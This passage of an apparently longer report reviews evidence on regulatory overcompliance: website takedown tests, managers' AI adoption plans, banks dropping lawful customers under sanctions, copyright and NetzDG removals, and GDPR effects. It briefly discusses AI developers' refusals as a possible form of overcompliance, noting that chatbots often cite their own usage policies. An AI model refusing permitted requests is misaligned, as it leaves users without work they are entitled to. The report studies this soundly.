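| A, search engine | Three websites about gambling | Said the rules did not apply to search engines, then removed every page of all three sites |
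| B, news site | One reader's comment on a movement for a new state, Telangana | Removed all 15 comments under the article |
| C, news site | One reader's comment in favour of legal sports betting | Removed it and the seven comments below it |
| D, web portal | The same three gambling websites | Rejected the notice, but the sites vanished from its search results |
| E, search engine | The same three gambling websites | Its Indian office denied responsibility, but the links were gone after a week |
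| F, online shop | A brand of nappies, said to cause rashes | Refused and threatened to sue |
| G, news site | Two readers' comments on Telangana | Removed both within 12 days |

Dara later heard that D might have been using E's search engine. If so, only five firms chose to remove anything, and D's refusal had no effect.

These results are harder to interpret than the Dutch ones because not all of the material was clearly lawful. Two of the gambling websites may have broken an Indian statute of 1867, although they also had separate sections for games of skill such as chess. The third only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. Read literally, a rule against material "relating to" gambling also covers those papers and the comment on sports betting. On that reading, the firms were obeying an overly broad rule. One of the two comments that G deleted said that student protesters should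 be thrashed, which a cautious editor might have removed anyway. The other, which Dara had written himself, said that the students should not resort to violence.

The clearest case of overcompliance is B's removal of 14 comments that nobody had complained about. One of them only asked whether students were involved in the violence at a university. C also deleted seven extra comments, but these ran consecutively below the targeted comment and may have been replies that the site's software deleted with it.

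The same firms neglected other parts of the rules. Five of the seven had not appointed the required complaints officer, perhaps because the rules were only months old. Firms had 36 hours to act on a notice, but B took about three days, E a week and G up to 12 days. These three had time to read a few comments, so they seem to have been unwilling to spend money on checking. Dara argues instead that the short deadline pushed firms into removing material mechanically.

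Most of what the firms did check was their own material. C examined its news article on gambling and defended it as a lawful contribution to a public debate, but deleted the readers' comments. The shop paid lawyers to defend the nappies. This fits the threshold model in the previous section, in which a firm refuses more readily when it gains little from saying yes. The support is weak, though, because the nappy complaint was far sillier than the others and, as Dara acknowledges, the Indian rules did not apply to a site's own articles.

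### Fear of liability or the cost of checking

In all three tests, the complaint almost certainly caused the removals, because pages that had been online for weeks came down soon after the notice arrived. The firms' reasons for complying are less certain. Ahlert and Dara both blame unclear law, but Ahlert and colleagues sent the same complaint to only one provider under the clearer American procedure, and Dara sent his notices only under the Indian rules. A host may also remove a page because a lawyer's opinion would cost more than the customer's account is worth.

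The two explanations overlap, because a host that faced no liability could leave every page up without checking. But they imply different remedies. A clearer definition of copyright infringement would not have kept the Multatuli page up, since the law on an author dead for 117 years was already clear. Nas recommends giving the customer at least three working days to answer and penalising providers for wrongful removals. Dara proposes that a host should have to remove material only if the person who posted it will not defend it, so the host would not have to judge the law.

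The people who ran the tests had views on the result. Bits of Freedom campaigns for digital rights, and the Centre for Internet & Society ran the fellowship behind Dara's study in partnership with Google India, whose parent company benefits from lighter liability. But Nas and Dara quote the notices and many of the replies, so readers can judge most cases for themselves. The method also deceives the staff who handle complaints, which Dara concedes is an ethical problem. It is hardest to use where the law punishes false notices, so researchers know least about the rules with the strongest safeguards.

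The tests are now 15 to 23 years old, and the firms tested handled complaints one at a time by email. Much larger sets of takedown records can show whether the pattern lasted. AI developers also differ from these hosts. When a developer refuses a request, usually nobody has accused it of anything, so it has no notice that could later prove it knew of a violation. The user who wanted the answer is also present and can object or try another product, unlike the silent customer in the Dutch test.

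### Managers who read about AI law

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) studied companies that use AI by asking managers about their plans rather than observing their actions. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version by the same four researchers, gives the details. The researchers recruited Americans through an online survey company in August 2019 and received 2,610 responses. They dropped people who were not managers, worked in businesses with fewer than 50 employees, admitted to not paying full attention or finished implausibly fast. That left 1,245 managers in health care, retail and the automotive and transport industries.

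Every manager read a paragraph on the spread of AI in business. A control group of about 250 then read that companies must think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. Four groups of similar size each read about one kind of regulation:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
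- the approach of the federal agency for their own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already applies to companies that use AI
- California's consumer privacy act, which was about to take effect

The researchers then asked managers how many business processes they would adopt AI for in the coming year, from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Managers who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act gave a number 0.55 lower, on average, than the control group, a difference of about 16 percent. The reminder of existing law reduced the number by at least as much. The text on privacy law had a significant effect only after the researchers adjusted for the managers' and firms' characteristics, and the text on industry agencies had no significant effect.

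All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety and accidents. The control group had also read about safety, so seeing the word can't fully explain the increase. But all four comparisons use the same control group, so if its members happened to care unusually little about safety, all four texts would appear to work.

A fall in planned adoption is not necessarily overcompliance. A manager who learns that a new law will require disclosures may sensibly decide that a marginal AI project is no longer worthwhile. The reminder of existing law is stronger evidence of overcompliance, because it described no new duty and planned adoption still fell. Lee and colleagues think that managers were unsure how old laws apply to AI and became more reluctant to adopt it when reminded of liability. Some may instead have learned of a real risk that they had been ignoring, in which case the lower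 level of adoption could be better.

The results for small firms are more suggestive. The fall in adoption was concentrated in firms with yearly revenue under $10 million, most of which would probably have been exempt from the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The Act was aimed at firms with at least $50 million in receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers. Managers of exempt firms who would have cut back were reacting to a law that did not cover them. But the text stressed what "firms" would have to disclose, so they may have assumed that theirs were included.

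In the automotive industry, none of the four texts significantly reduced adoption. Larsen and Lee (2022), in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, attribute this to the relaxed attitude of the federal road safety agency, which favours voluntary guidance. Managers from the industry also made up less than a fifth of the sample, or about 46 per group, which is too few to detect a moderate effect.

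Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* notes that it measured managers' intentions, not their behaviour. The managers spent about seven minutes on the whole survey and answered straight after reading about the law. A real decision to adopt AI takes months and involves lawyers, budgets and competitors, and the effect of one paragraph might not last that long.

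A company can also become more concerned about safety without becoming safer. When the managers divided a hypothetical AI budget, those who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act gave 3 percentage points more to developing an AI strategy. They made up most of the difference by giving less to buying AI software and to training employees to use AI. A company that cuts training may have more accidents with the systems it already runs.

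## Bank and trade records under sanctions

Banks that handle international payments work under the conditions in which economic models predict overcompliance. Liability under US sanctions is strict, fines can be very large, and a small customer earns a bank very little. Payment and customs records show what firms did, whereas the survey of managers covered only their plans. The records show that lawful trade and payments fell, but they provide much weaker evidence of how much of the fall came from fear of penalties.

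The largest shock came in June 2014, when US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion, according to *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023). The previous record was HSBC's $1.9 billion fine in 2012. The US Department of Justice also made clear that it could bring any transaction, anywhere in the world, before an American court if the transaction threatened the American financial system.

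### From a name check to a dropped country

A bank first compares the names on a payment with the sanctions lists. Many innocent people share a name with someone on a list, so an employee must check the matches. If the customer is a company, the bank must also find out whether listed persons own half of it or more. For a risky customer or country, a senior manager also approves the relationship, and staff study past transactions and regularly update their information on the owners.

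These extra checks can cost more than the account is worth. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites one British bank's estimate that they add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of serving a foreign bank, which is normally £2,400 at most. Suppose an account brings in £12,000 and normally costs £2,400 to serve. The extra checks would turn the bank's £9,600 profit into anything from a £2,600 profit to a £10,400 loss. Even in the better case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £5 million penalty would make the account unprofitable, because it would cost the bank £5,000 on average.

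Much of this cost depends on the country, so the bank reaches the same answer for each customer. Eventually it can save money by closing every account linked to that country without reviewing the customers.

The narrower definition of overcompliance excludes decisions made only to save money. Under this definition, the bank overcomplies only if it could do the required checks and still make a profit, but leaves because it fears a fine. In the example, whether the bank overcomplies depends on whether the checks cost £7,000 or £20,000, and outsiders rarely know such figures.

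### Lawful trade with Russia

In 2014, 37 countries imposed sanctions on Russia over its actions in Ukraine. The sanctions covered specific people, several large banks, military and dual-use goods, and some oil industry equipment. Russia responded in August with an embargo on many foods from these countries. Western firms could still legally sell Russia most other goods, such as clothes and furniture.

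Most of the loss in Western exports to Russia was in goods that neither side had banned. Crozet and Hinz (2020), in *Friendly fire*, estimate that the sanctioning countries had lost $42 billion of exports by the end of 2015, or 0.3 percent of their total exports. Russia lost $53 billion, or 7.4 percent. In an earlier draft with slightly different totals, Crozet and Hinz (2017) found that the foods under Russia's embargo made up only 9 percent of the Western loss. They also excluded arms and the categories of energy equipment that needed export approval, so Western bans on those goods cannot explain the rest.

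These losses are the gap between actual trade and what a statistical model predicted. The model used monthly figures for 78 countries and accounted for each country's total sales and purchases and the usual cost of trade between each pair. These adjustments mattered because the oil price and the rouble collapsed during the same period, so Russia would have bought less from everyone even without sanctions. Countries that imposed no sanctions also sold less to Russia in early 2015, and the model predicted that fall almost exactly. Only the sanctioning countries sold much less than predicted.

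To find the cause, Crozet and Hinz used the customs records of 5,746 French firms to compare each firm's sales to Russia with its sales of the same product to 15 other European countries. Their early results, published in a 2016 VoxEU column, show that after August 2014 firms became 12 percent less likely to export non-embargoed goods to Russia, and that the value of those exports fell by 7 percent.

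Goods whose sellers often use letters of credit did worse than other goods. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the exporter on proof of shipment, which suggests that the problem was with the banks. Russian shoppers were probably not boycotting France, because recognisably French brands did no worse than other goods.

Sanctions may not have caused the whole fall. In the same column, across all goods, French firms were already 8.2 percent less likely to export to Russia between December 2013 and February 2014, before any country had imposed sanctions. After August 2014 they were 14.1 percent less likely. More than half of the fall in the number of exporters therefore came before firms had any sanctions to overcomply with.

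Some of the later losses also had causes other than overcompliance. The sanctions weakened Russian banks, and an exporter who rejects a weak bank's letter of credit may be afraid of not being paid. In the published version, Crozet and Hinz attribute the losses to increased "country risk", a term that covers both this fear and the fear of breaking the law. They give good evidence that lawful trade fell, but they do not estimate how much of the fall came from firms trying to avoid penalties.

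### Exporters who lost their link to the world's banks

The BNP Paribas fine affected countries that were not under sanctions. A local bank in Bosnia usually has no account with a buyer's bank in Canada, so it relies on a correspondent bank, a larger bank that holds money for it and passes on its payments. After the fine, many large banks reduced the number of foreign banks they served this way.

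Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They asked local banks when they had lost correspondents, and mapped the banks' branches. They then compared exporters in towns where at least one branch belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent with exporters in towns where no bank with a branch there had yet lost one. The comparison covered 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities. Each affected firm had a match in the same country and industry with similar exports, assets and productivity.

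In the year of the loss, firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than the firms they were matched with. After four years the gap was 35 percentage points, and the affected firms employed 12 percent fewer people. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. A gap of 35 points is surprisingly large for an average that includes firms whose own bank had lost nothing. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, gives later figures and compares firms according to their main bank. The likelihood of exporting falls by 5.2 points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, when export revenue is 57 percent lower. Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report in the version forthcoming in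 the *Review of Financial Studies* that some firms closed.

Most of these exporters had presumably never dealt with the correspondent bank, and nobody had accused them of anything. Proving their honesty would not have helped, because the correspondent had dropped their bank. Users of an app would be in a similar position if the developer of the AI model behind it withdrew the model from their country.

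### Smaller effects in payment records

Collin and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they studied the "grey list" on which FATF names countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks can expect regulators to look harder at payments involving these countries, although the grey list is not a sanctions list. The data covered 2004 to mid-2014 and came from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

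After a country joined the FATF list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by 7 to 10 percent. The number it sent did not consistently change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade. FATF announces its decisions at three meetings a year, nearly always in the same months, which makes it less likely that some other event caused the fall. Payments also did not fall significantly before a listing.

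Earlier studies found even less. Collin and colleagues cite one on 38 tax havens that found little effect from FATF's listings, and another on international bank lending that found no consistent effect. The first covered the early 2000s, when fines were rare. The second used yearly net figures, which can hide a fall in one direction.

The studies of grey-listing and of lost correspondents are consistent. The SWIFT data end in mid-2014, just when BNP Paribas was fined, and most of the losses that Borchert and colleagues describe came later. Losing a correspondent can also cut a bank off from the rest of the world, while grey-listing leaves a country's banks connected. And in a count of payments, a worker's $50 transfer counts the same as a factory's $5 million order, so the count may be a poor guide to trade.

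A third estimate lies between them. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny used differences in the timing of FATF's country evaluations and found that stronger rules against money laundering reduced trade between countries by 4 percent, mainly in goods that launderers tend to use. The loss should have been spread more evenly across goods if banks had been withdrawing from whole countries indiscriminately. Foreign direct investment rose by 8 percent, so stricter rules may also have made some countries more attractive to investors.

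### Profit or fear

Surveys of banks suggest that cost and fear of enforcement both mattered. Borchert and colleagues asked 91 local banks in 28 economies why correspondents had withdrawn. The most common answer, at 37 percent, was that the business no longer justified the cost of the extra checks. Another 32 percent named stricter enforcement of rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3 percent named lower demand from customers. But the respondents were the banks that correspondents had been dropping, and a bank with poor controls has good reason to blame regulators.

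The banks that cut ties gave similar answers. Collin and colleagues cite a World Bank survey in which over 60 percent of large international banks said the cost of checking customers had contributed to the decline. This doesn't show that the law required all of that checking, because a bank may check more than it has to in order to protect itself.

The grey list is a better test because it has several levels. At the lowest level, FATF asked its members only to consider the information it had published about a country, and it called for extra checks only at the next level up. Yet payments to countries at the lowest level fell by about 8 percent. This looks like overcompliance, since FATF had asked for nothing that would stop a payment. But the estimate is imprecise, and national regulators may have asked for more than FATF did.

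Another result from the same study by Collin and colleagues suggests that fear of regulators was not the main cause. Such fear should have reduced payments most from countries with strict enforcement, but the study found no such pattern, and payments from countries with weak controls fell more. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economist Stebunovs, is more consistent with the fear explanation. It finds that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. But strict regulators also make banks carry out legally required checks, which could explain some of the higher cost.

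The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking put profitability first among the causes. The law firm Davis Polk objects that this plays down the government's own part, since compliance costs and the risk of enforcement make many of these accounts unprofitable. Davis Polk advises banks, so it has an interest in this view, but the arithmetic of the £12,000 account supports it. The strategy relied on consultations with several dozen organisations and not on account records, so it could not measure how much each cause contributed.

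The evidence supports the conclusion that tougher enforcement made banks withdraw from lawful business. Part of that withdrawal was a response to the cost of required checks and part was probably overcompliance, but none of the studies can show how large each part was.

### Aid, remittances and medicine

The Treasury strategy named three groups that de-risking had hit especially hard: smaller money-transfer firms, non-profit organisations working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through correspondents. All three bring banks little revenue and are expensive to check.

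Suppose a medical charity wants to send $20,000 to a clinic in a country under sanctions, and the law allows the payment. The bank might earn $40 from it. To confirm that the payment is lawful, the bank has to check the clinic, its suppliers and the local bank, which could take a specialist a day. The bank may refuse even if it expects to find nothing wrong, because humanitarian exemptions make the payment legal without covering the cost of the checks.

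Rosenberg, presenting the strategy for the Treasury, said that de-risking hampers remittances (the money migrants send home) and prevents the transfer of humanitarian aid and disaster relief, but she gave no figures. Collin and colleagues cite somewhat firmer evidence on remittances. Australia's financial intelligence agency found that payments between Australia and six countries, including Somalia, declined during 2014 and 2015, and attributed the decline to de-risking.

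Banks' withdrawal may also have made it harder to import medicine. Borchert and De Haas's column extends the analysis to 17 emerging European markets. Among them, import growth was 24 percentage points lower in countries that had lost many correspondent banks than in those that had lost few or none, and export growth was 8 points lower. Importers of medicine use the same payment services as other importers, but these figures cover all goods and do not show whether patients went without treatment.

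### Whether de-risking served its purpose

Some of the extra caution probably helped. Borchert and colleagues write that large fines appear to have prevented further sanctions violations since the BNP Paribas case. The lost trade with Russia also put more pressure on its economy than the sanctions required. A government that wanted to hurt the Russian economy as a whole might welcome that, but Western governments had chosen targeted measures meant to leave most ordinary trade alone, and their own exporters bore part of the loss.

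It is much harder to see what sanctions policy gained when Croatian or Bosnian exporters lost their foreign customers. Correspondent banks' withdrawal may even have made payments harder to follow. In the survey by Borchert and colleagues, American and German banks made up 73 percent of correspondents in 2013 and 60 percent in 2019. Banks from other countries filled only part of the gap, and payments began to pass through longer and more expensive chains of banks. Each extra bank puts the people checking a payment one step further from the customer who sent it.

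In Global Trade Review's *The new iron curtain*, a source in the trade says that before 2022 some banks in Central Asia and the Caucasus had no major American or European bank to supply them with dollars, so they got dollars through a Russian bank. The lack of Western correspondent banks had made them more dependent on Russia. The sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine then closed that route.

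The SWIFT records show no sign that senders routed money around strict countries. If they had, payments to grey-listed countries from places with weak controls should have risen, but they fell. However, the records omit cash and informal money dealers, the channels regulators find hardest to watch. Rosenberg's warning that de-risking drives money out of the regulated system is plausible, but bank records cannot test it.

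Caution could also defeat its purpose through defensive reporting, as in the "crying wolf" model. In the strongest version of that model, more pressure leaves investigators worse off. Lee, Fracassi and Roukny's finding that FATF's evaluations increased the detection of money-laundering cases by 37 percent counts against that version. Most reports may still not be useful, because investigators could find more cases while ignoring a growing share of what banks send them. The study also found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking, the crimes that produce much of the money.

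### American policy from 2023 to 2026

The Treasury had tried to reassure banks before its 2023 strategy, but the law firm Steptoe called an earlier statement on correspondent banking "pretty cold" comfort after years of multi-billion-dollar penalties. In the 2023 strategy, the Treasury recommended more consistent supervision, better training for bank examiners and updated guidance on money-transfer firms. It also called for rules under which banks would design their controls according to risk (Nicodemus, 2023).

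Davis Polk noted that banks believe examiners care about technical requirements, regardless of official policy, and spend their money accordingly. Guidance that tells banks to concentrate on the most serious risks therefore helps only if examiners let them do less elsewhere.

In April 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and three banking regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. A bank that no longer expects punishment for one missed report has less reason to report everything or to drop a whole class of customers, but it may also have less reason to look for criminals.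 In late October FinCEN's overhaul was still a proposal, and observers disagreed over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker (Haque, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, 2026).

These proposals concern money laundering and do not change the strict liability for sanctions violations. Another reform could make sanctions checks harder. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their true owners to the government. A month later, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that FinCEN was preparing a rule on what banks must do to identify their clients' owners. If banks have to find out more on their own while facing the same penalties for missing a sanctioned owner, small customers with complicated ownership will become less attractive to them.

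## Removal records and market data under content and privacy law

Large websites publish counts of what they remove, whereas banks do not publish lists of the customers they drop. The websites' records cover millions of items, while the tests with false complaints covered 19 firms. The records confirm that websites remove a lot of lawful material, but they remove most of it under their own rules, and it is hard to tell whether the law made those rules stricter. Data on Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, are also hard to interpret. After the law took effect in May 2018, firms stored less data and fewer new apps appeared, but one of the law's aims was to make firms hold less data, so the drop in stored data is not clear evidence of overcompliance.

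### Copyright notices

Many of the copyright complaints that Google receives are wrong or doubtful. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests that copyright owners and their agents sent over six months. Most asked Google to remove a link from its web search, and all those in the sample appeared to come from automated systems. The researchers and a team of law students checked the sample by hand and found that in 4.2 percent of requests, the link clearly led to something other than the work named in the complaint. That suggests about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set, though the true number could be from 2 million to 7 million.

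Another 28.4 percent raised other doubts. More than 15 percent of all requests did not properly identify the work or the alleged copy. About 7 percent concerned possible fair use, the American exception for uses such as parody and criticism.

Complaints about Google's image search came mainly from individuals and small businesses, and 70 percent of them raised serious doubts. One person sent more than half of the complaints, and none of hers concerned copyright. Excluding her complaints, the share was 37 percent.

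A post on a University of Akron blog argues that the notices are much less questionable than the study claims. Possible fair use is weaker evidence of a mistake than a link to the wrong film. Google, which has to process the notices, also paid for part of the research but did not review the results before publication.

The sample shows what people asked Google to remove, but not what it removed, so Urban and colleagues relied on surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices to study removals. Most services said they remove material when they are unsure about a complaint, and four removed everything they received complaints about. One said leaving disputed material online meant "betting the company". A court can award a copyright owner up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while a user whose lawful file is removed can recover only proven losses, and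 the service's terms often rule out even that.

Much of this is compliance with a blunt rule, because a host can lose its safe harbour by ignoring a formally valid notice, even if the claim is wrong. But American courts have held that a notice does not make a host aware of an infringement unless it identifies the material specifically. A host that removes files after a vaguer notice therefore does more than the law requires.

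Some large services go much further, using filters that block suspected copies before anyone complains or stop users from posting a removed file again. In Universal Music's case against the video site Veoh, a federal appeals court held that the safe harbour did not require such filters. They are the clearest excess in the study, but fear of penalties is only one reason for them. They also help services handle millions of notices, and some services have agreed to extra measures in contracts with copyright owners.

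The law lets users object to a removal by sending a counter-notice, but they almost never do. Only one of the services and copyright owners in the study received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. To send one, users must give the complainant their name and address, and many are afraid of being sued. One service described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who had filed complaints about their former wives' pictures in order to get the women's addresses. Even when a user objects, the law makes services wait at least ten days before restoring a file, though some remove files within minutes. In October 2008, a month before the presidential election, John McCain's campaign lost several advertisements from YouTube this way.

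### Complaints under Germany's hate speech law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) seemed likely to cause over-blocking. From January 2018, large social networks had 24 hours after a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, and usually seven days to remove other unlawful ones. A network that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million, but the law set no penalty for removing too much. The government explained that a post was manifestly unlawful if no "in-depth examination" was necessary, but it did not say how much examination counted as in-depth.

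Yet the networks rejected most complaints. The table shows their figures for the first half of 2018, as reported in *NetzDG-Berichte* (Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann, 2018) and *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019).

| Network | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |

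Together the three networks removed 18 percent of what users reported. The shares fell in the second half of the year. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Twitter then acted on 9 percent of complaints and YouTube on 22 percent.

Heldt concludes that the fear of over-blocking does not seem to have come true. The figures show that the networks, unlike four of the American services, didn't simply delete whatever people complained about. But they can't show how many removals were mistakes, because nobody outside the companies knows how many complaints were justified. If only 5 percent of the posts reported to Twitter were illegal, more than half of the posts it removed would have been lawful.

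Facebook received very few complaints because its NetzDG form was harder to find and warned users that a false statement could be punishable. YouTube and Twitter put the NetzDG option in the menu that users open to report a post, while Facebook put its form on a separate page, which users could reach through a link beside the company's legal information. Heldt thinks this very likely broke the rule that a complaint procedure must be "easily recognisable", which would make it undercompliance.

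Facebook gave careful attention to the few complaints it received. According to its *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018), about 65 people handled 886 reports in six months, or about 14 each, and the company consulted outside lawyers 54 times. A firm can therefore spend heavily on one part of a law while neglecting another.

### The deleted comments

A later study seems to point the other way. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), from The Future of Free Speech, tracked comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to news organisations, politicians or parties in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks in each country in the summer of 2023, software collected the comments on recent posts every eight to ten minutes and recorded which later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4 percent) disappeared.

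Legal experts then examined 1,000 deleted comments from each platform in Germany and France, and all of the roughly 800 from each platform in Sweden. Between 87.5 and 99.7 percent were lawful, depending on the country and platform. More than half of the comments in every sample were ordinary opinions with no insults, such as a German comment denying that there was a climate crisis.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, suggests that deleting too much may be a bigger problem than deleting too little. The study cannot establish this because the experts did not examine the comments that stayed online. Based on their samples, about 2,200 of the deleted comments were illegal. If one in 500 of the 1.23 million comments that stayed online was illegal, more illegal comments stayed up than were deleted.

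The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. A commenter might have done so to correct a typing error. Some deletions were clearly useful. On the Swedish Facebook pages, 29.5 percent of the deleted comments were spam. Common spam across the study included advertisements for love spells and near-identical friendship proposals from strangers.

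Germany had the highest share of lawful comments among those that disappeared, at 98.9 percent on YouTube and 99.7 percent on Facebook. The think tank suggests that fear of NetzDG fines may be the reason, but two other figures in its report weaken this explanation. On Facebook, 0.58 percent of all comments disappeared in Germany, compared with 1.19 percent in France, which had no such law. An earlier study of five Danish news pages on Facebook found that 98.9 percent of deleted comments were lawful, and Denmark had no such law either.

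### House rules and legal rules

The German complaint figures seem to conflict with the data on deleted comments because the two cover different things. For example, a comment that calls a journalist vermin may break Facebook's own rules on hate speech. If Facebook's software finds it, or a reader reports it with the ordinary button, Facebook deletes it, but the NetzDG figures include it only if someone also fills in the NetzDG form.

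Even then, the company may not consider German law. All three networks first checked whether a reported post broke their own rules, and removed it worldwide if it did. They checked the post against German criminal law only if it didn't break those rules, and could then block an unlawful post in Germany alone. The removals in the table therefore include posts that broke a network's rules but not German law.

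Platforms' own rules account for far more removals than legal complaints do. Meta, Facebook's owner, said it found 89 to 95 percent of the content it acted on in mid-2023 without a user's report. YouTube removed more than 853 million comments worldwide in the first three months of that year. It had removed about 58,000 items in six months under Germany's NetzDG.

Companies have good business reasons to prefer their own rules. A moderator can apply one worldwide rule against insults faster than a lawyer can apply the German criminal code, and advertisers dislike abuse whether or not it is legal. But the Counter Extremism Project, which wants platforms to remove more terrorist material, points out that a company can also avoid liability under NetzDG by relying on its own rules. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by making its rules broader than the law.

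Removing a post under a company's own rules is overcompliance only if the company broadened those rules, or enforced them more strictly, because of the law. Heldt suggests that networks might broaden their rules to cover several countries' definitions of hate speech at once, but finds no sign of a large change in Germany. Showing such a change would require comparing how a company treated the same kinds of posts before and after the law, and neither the complaint figures nor the deleted comments allow that comparison.

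The same problem affects evidence about AI. A chatbot that refuses a request usually cites the developer's own usage policy rather than a law. Counting only refusals that mention a law would therefore miss most of any overcompliance, while counting every refusal would greatly exaggerate it.

### Newer laws in Europe and Britain

The EU's Digital Services Act has largely replaced Germany's NetzDG. Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law* says that NetzDG stopped applying to YouTube on 25 August 2023. The new Act requires platforms to explain their removals in a public database, where they cite house rules far more often than illegality. This makes it easier to distinguish the two kinds of removal, but platforms still don't have to say why a house rule exists.

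In 2026 the main complaint was that platforms remove too little. Davies (2026), in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles users' disputes under the Act, found that Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube systematically failed to enforce their own rules on hate speech. Its cases come from users who chose to appeal, so they can't show platforms' overall error rate.

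Both complaints can be true, because an inaccurate filter will delete harmless jokes and miss real threats. Making the filter stricter would catch more threats but also delete more jokes.

In Britain, some volunteers closed small discussion forums because they could not take on the work or legal risk created by the Online Safety Act, whose main duties began to apply in 2025. A hobby forum earns its owner little or nothing, so even a modest duty to assess risks can lead her to close it. Closing was overcompliance if the owner feared a large fine for something the law would have allowed, but not if she understood the duty correctly and found it too much work.

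### What websites did when the GDPR arrived

The best evidence that fear of privacy fines made firms cut back is data on websites' use of vendors, the outside companies whose software counts visitors, shows advertisements and so on. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Sites that faced larger potential penalties dropped more vendors.

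That pattern suggests that fear of fines mattered, but it does not show that the sites overcomplied. The law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, and some sites had probably been sharing it with vendors without one, so they were complying with the law when they dropped those vendors.

By the end of 2018, the overall decline in vendor use had disappeared. The sites may have panicked at first and then learned that most of their vendors were lawful. Or they may have noticed that regulators were issuing few fines and gone back to breaking the law. Johnson and colleagues found that the decline lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. This fits the second explanation slightly better, although advertising vendors also had more personal data and so more reason to worry.

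Small vendors suffered most, because websites were more likely to keep the largest ones. A cautious website might reasonably trust a large vendor to have better lawyers. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the published version, reports that the market became 17 percent more concentrated and that Facebook and Google gained share. The law was meant to limit the use of personal data, but for at least a few months it helped two of the companies that hold the most of it.

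Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect. The law applies to foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and a paper written for Chicago might not count. Tracking European readers to show them advertisements could bring a paper under the law, but it could have stopped tracking them and kept the site open. Blocking them all therefore went further than the law required. Fear of a fine may not have been the main reason, since a local paper earns so little from European readers that even a few hours of legal advice could cost more than those readers bring in.

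### Less data and fewer apps

Firms in many other industries also cut back on data storage and computing. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of a large cloud-computing company to study 37,304 firms, about half in Europe and half in the United States. It excludes multinationals, which the GDPR may cover only in part. It compares European firms with American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud computing before the law. The two groups had followed similar trends until 2018. Two years later, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than the American ones and did 15 percent less computing.

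Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR affected firms as if it had made data 22 percent more expensive. They inferred this from how much firms' data storage fell relative to their computing, since firms need computing to use their data and can't easily substitute one for the other. The increase was 28 percent for software firms and 15 percent for manufacturers. Firms' total production costs rose by less than 1 percent, because data is a small part of their spending, but this still came to about €18 billion a year across the industries studied.

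This evidence doesn't separate overcompliance from compliance. The 22 percent includes security measures that the law requires as well as the expected cost of fines. The cloud records don't show what the firms deleted. Storage would have fallen whether a shop erased the addresses of customers who had not bought anything for ten years, as the law intended, or went too far and erased sales figures that contained no personal data.

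The effect on apps was larger but is less certain. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

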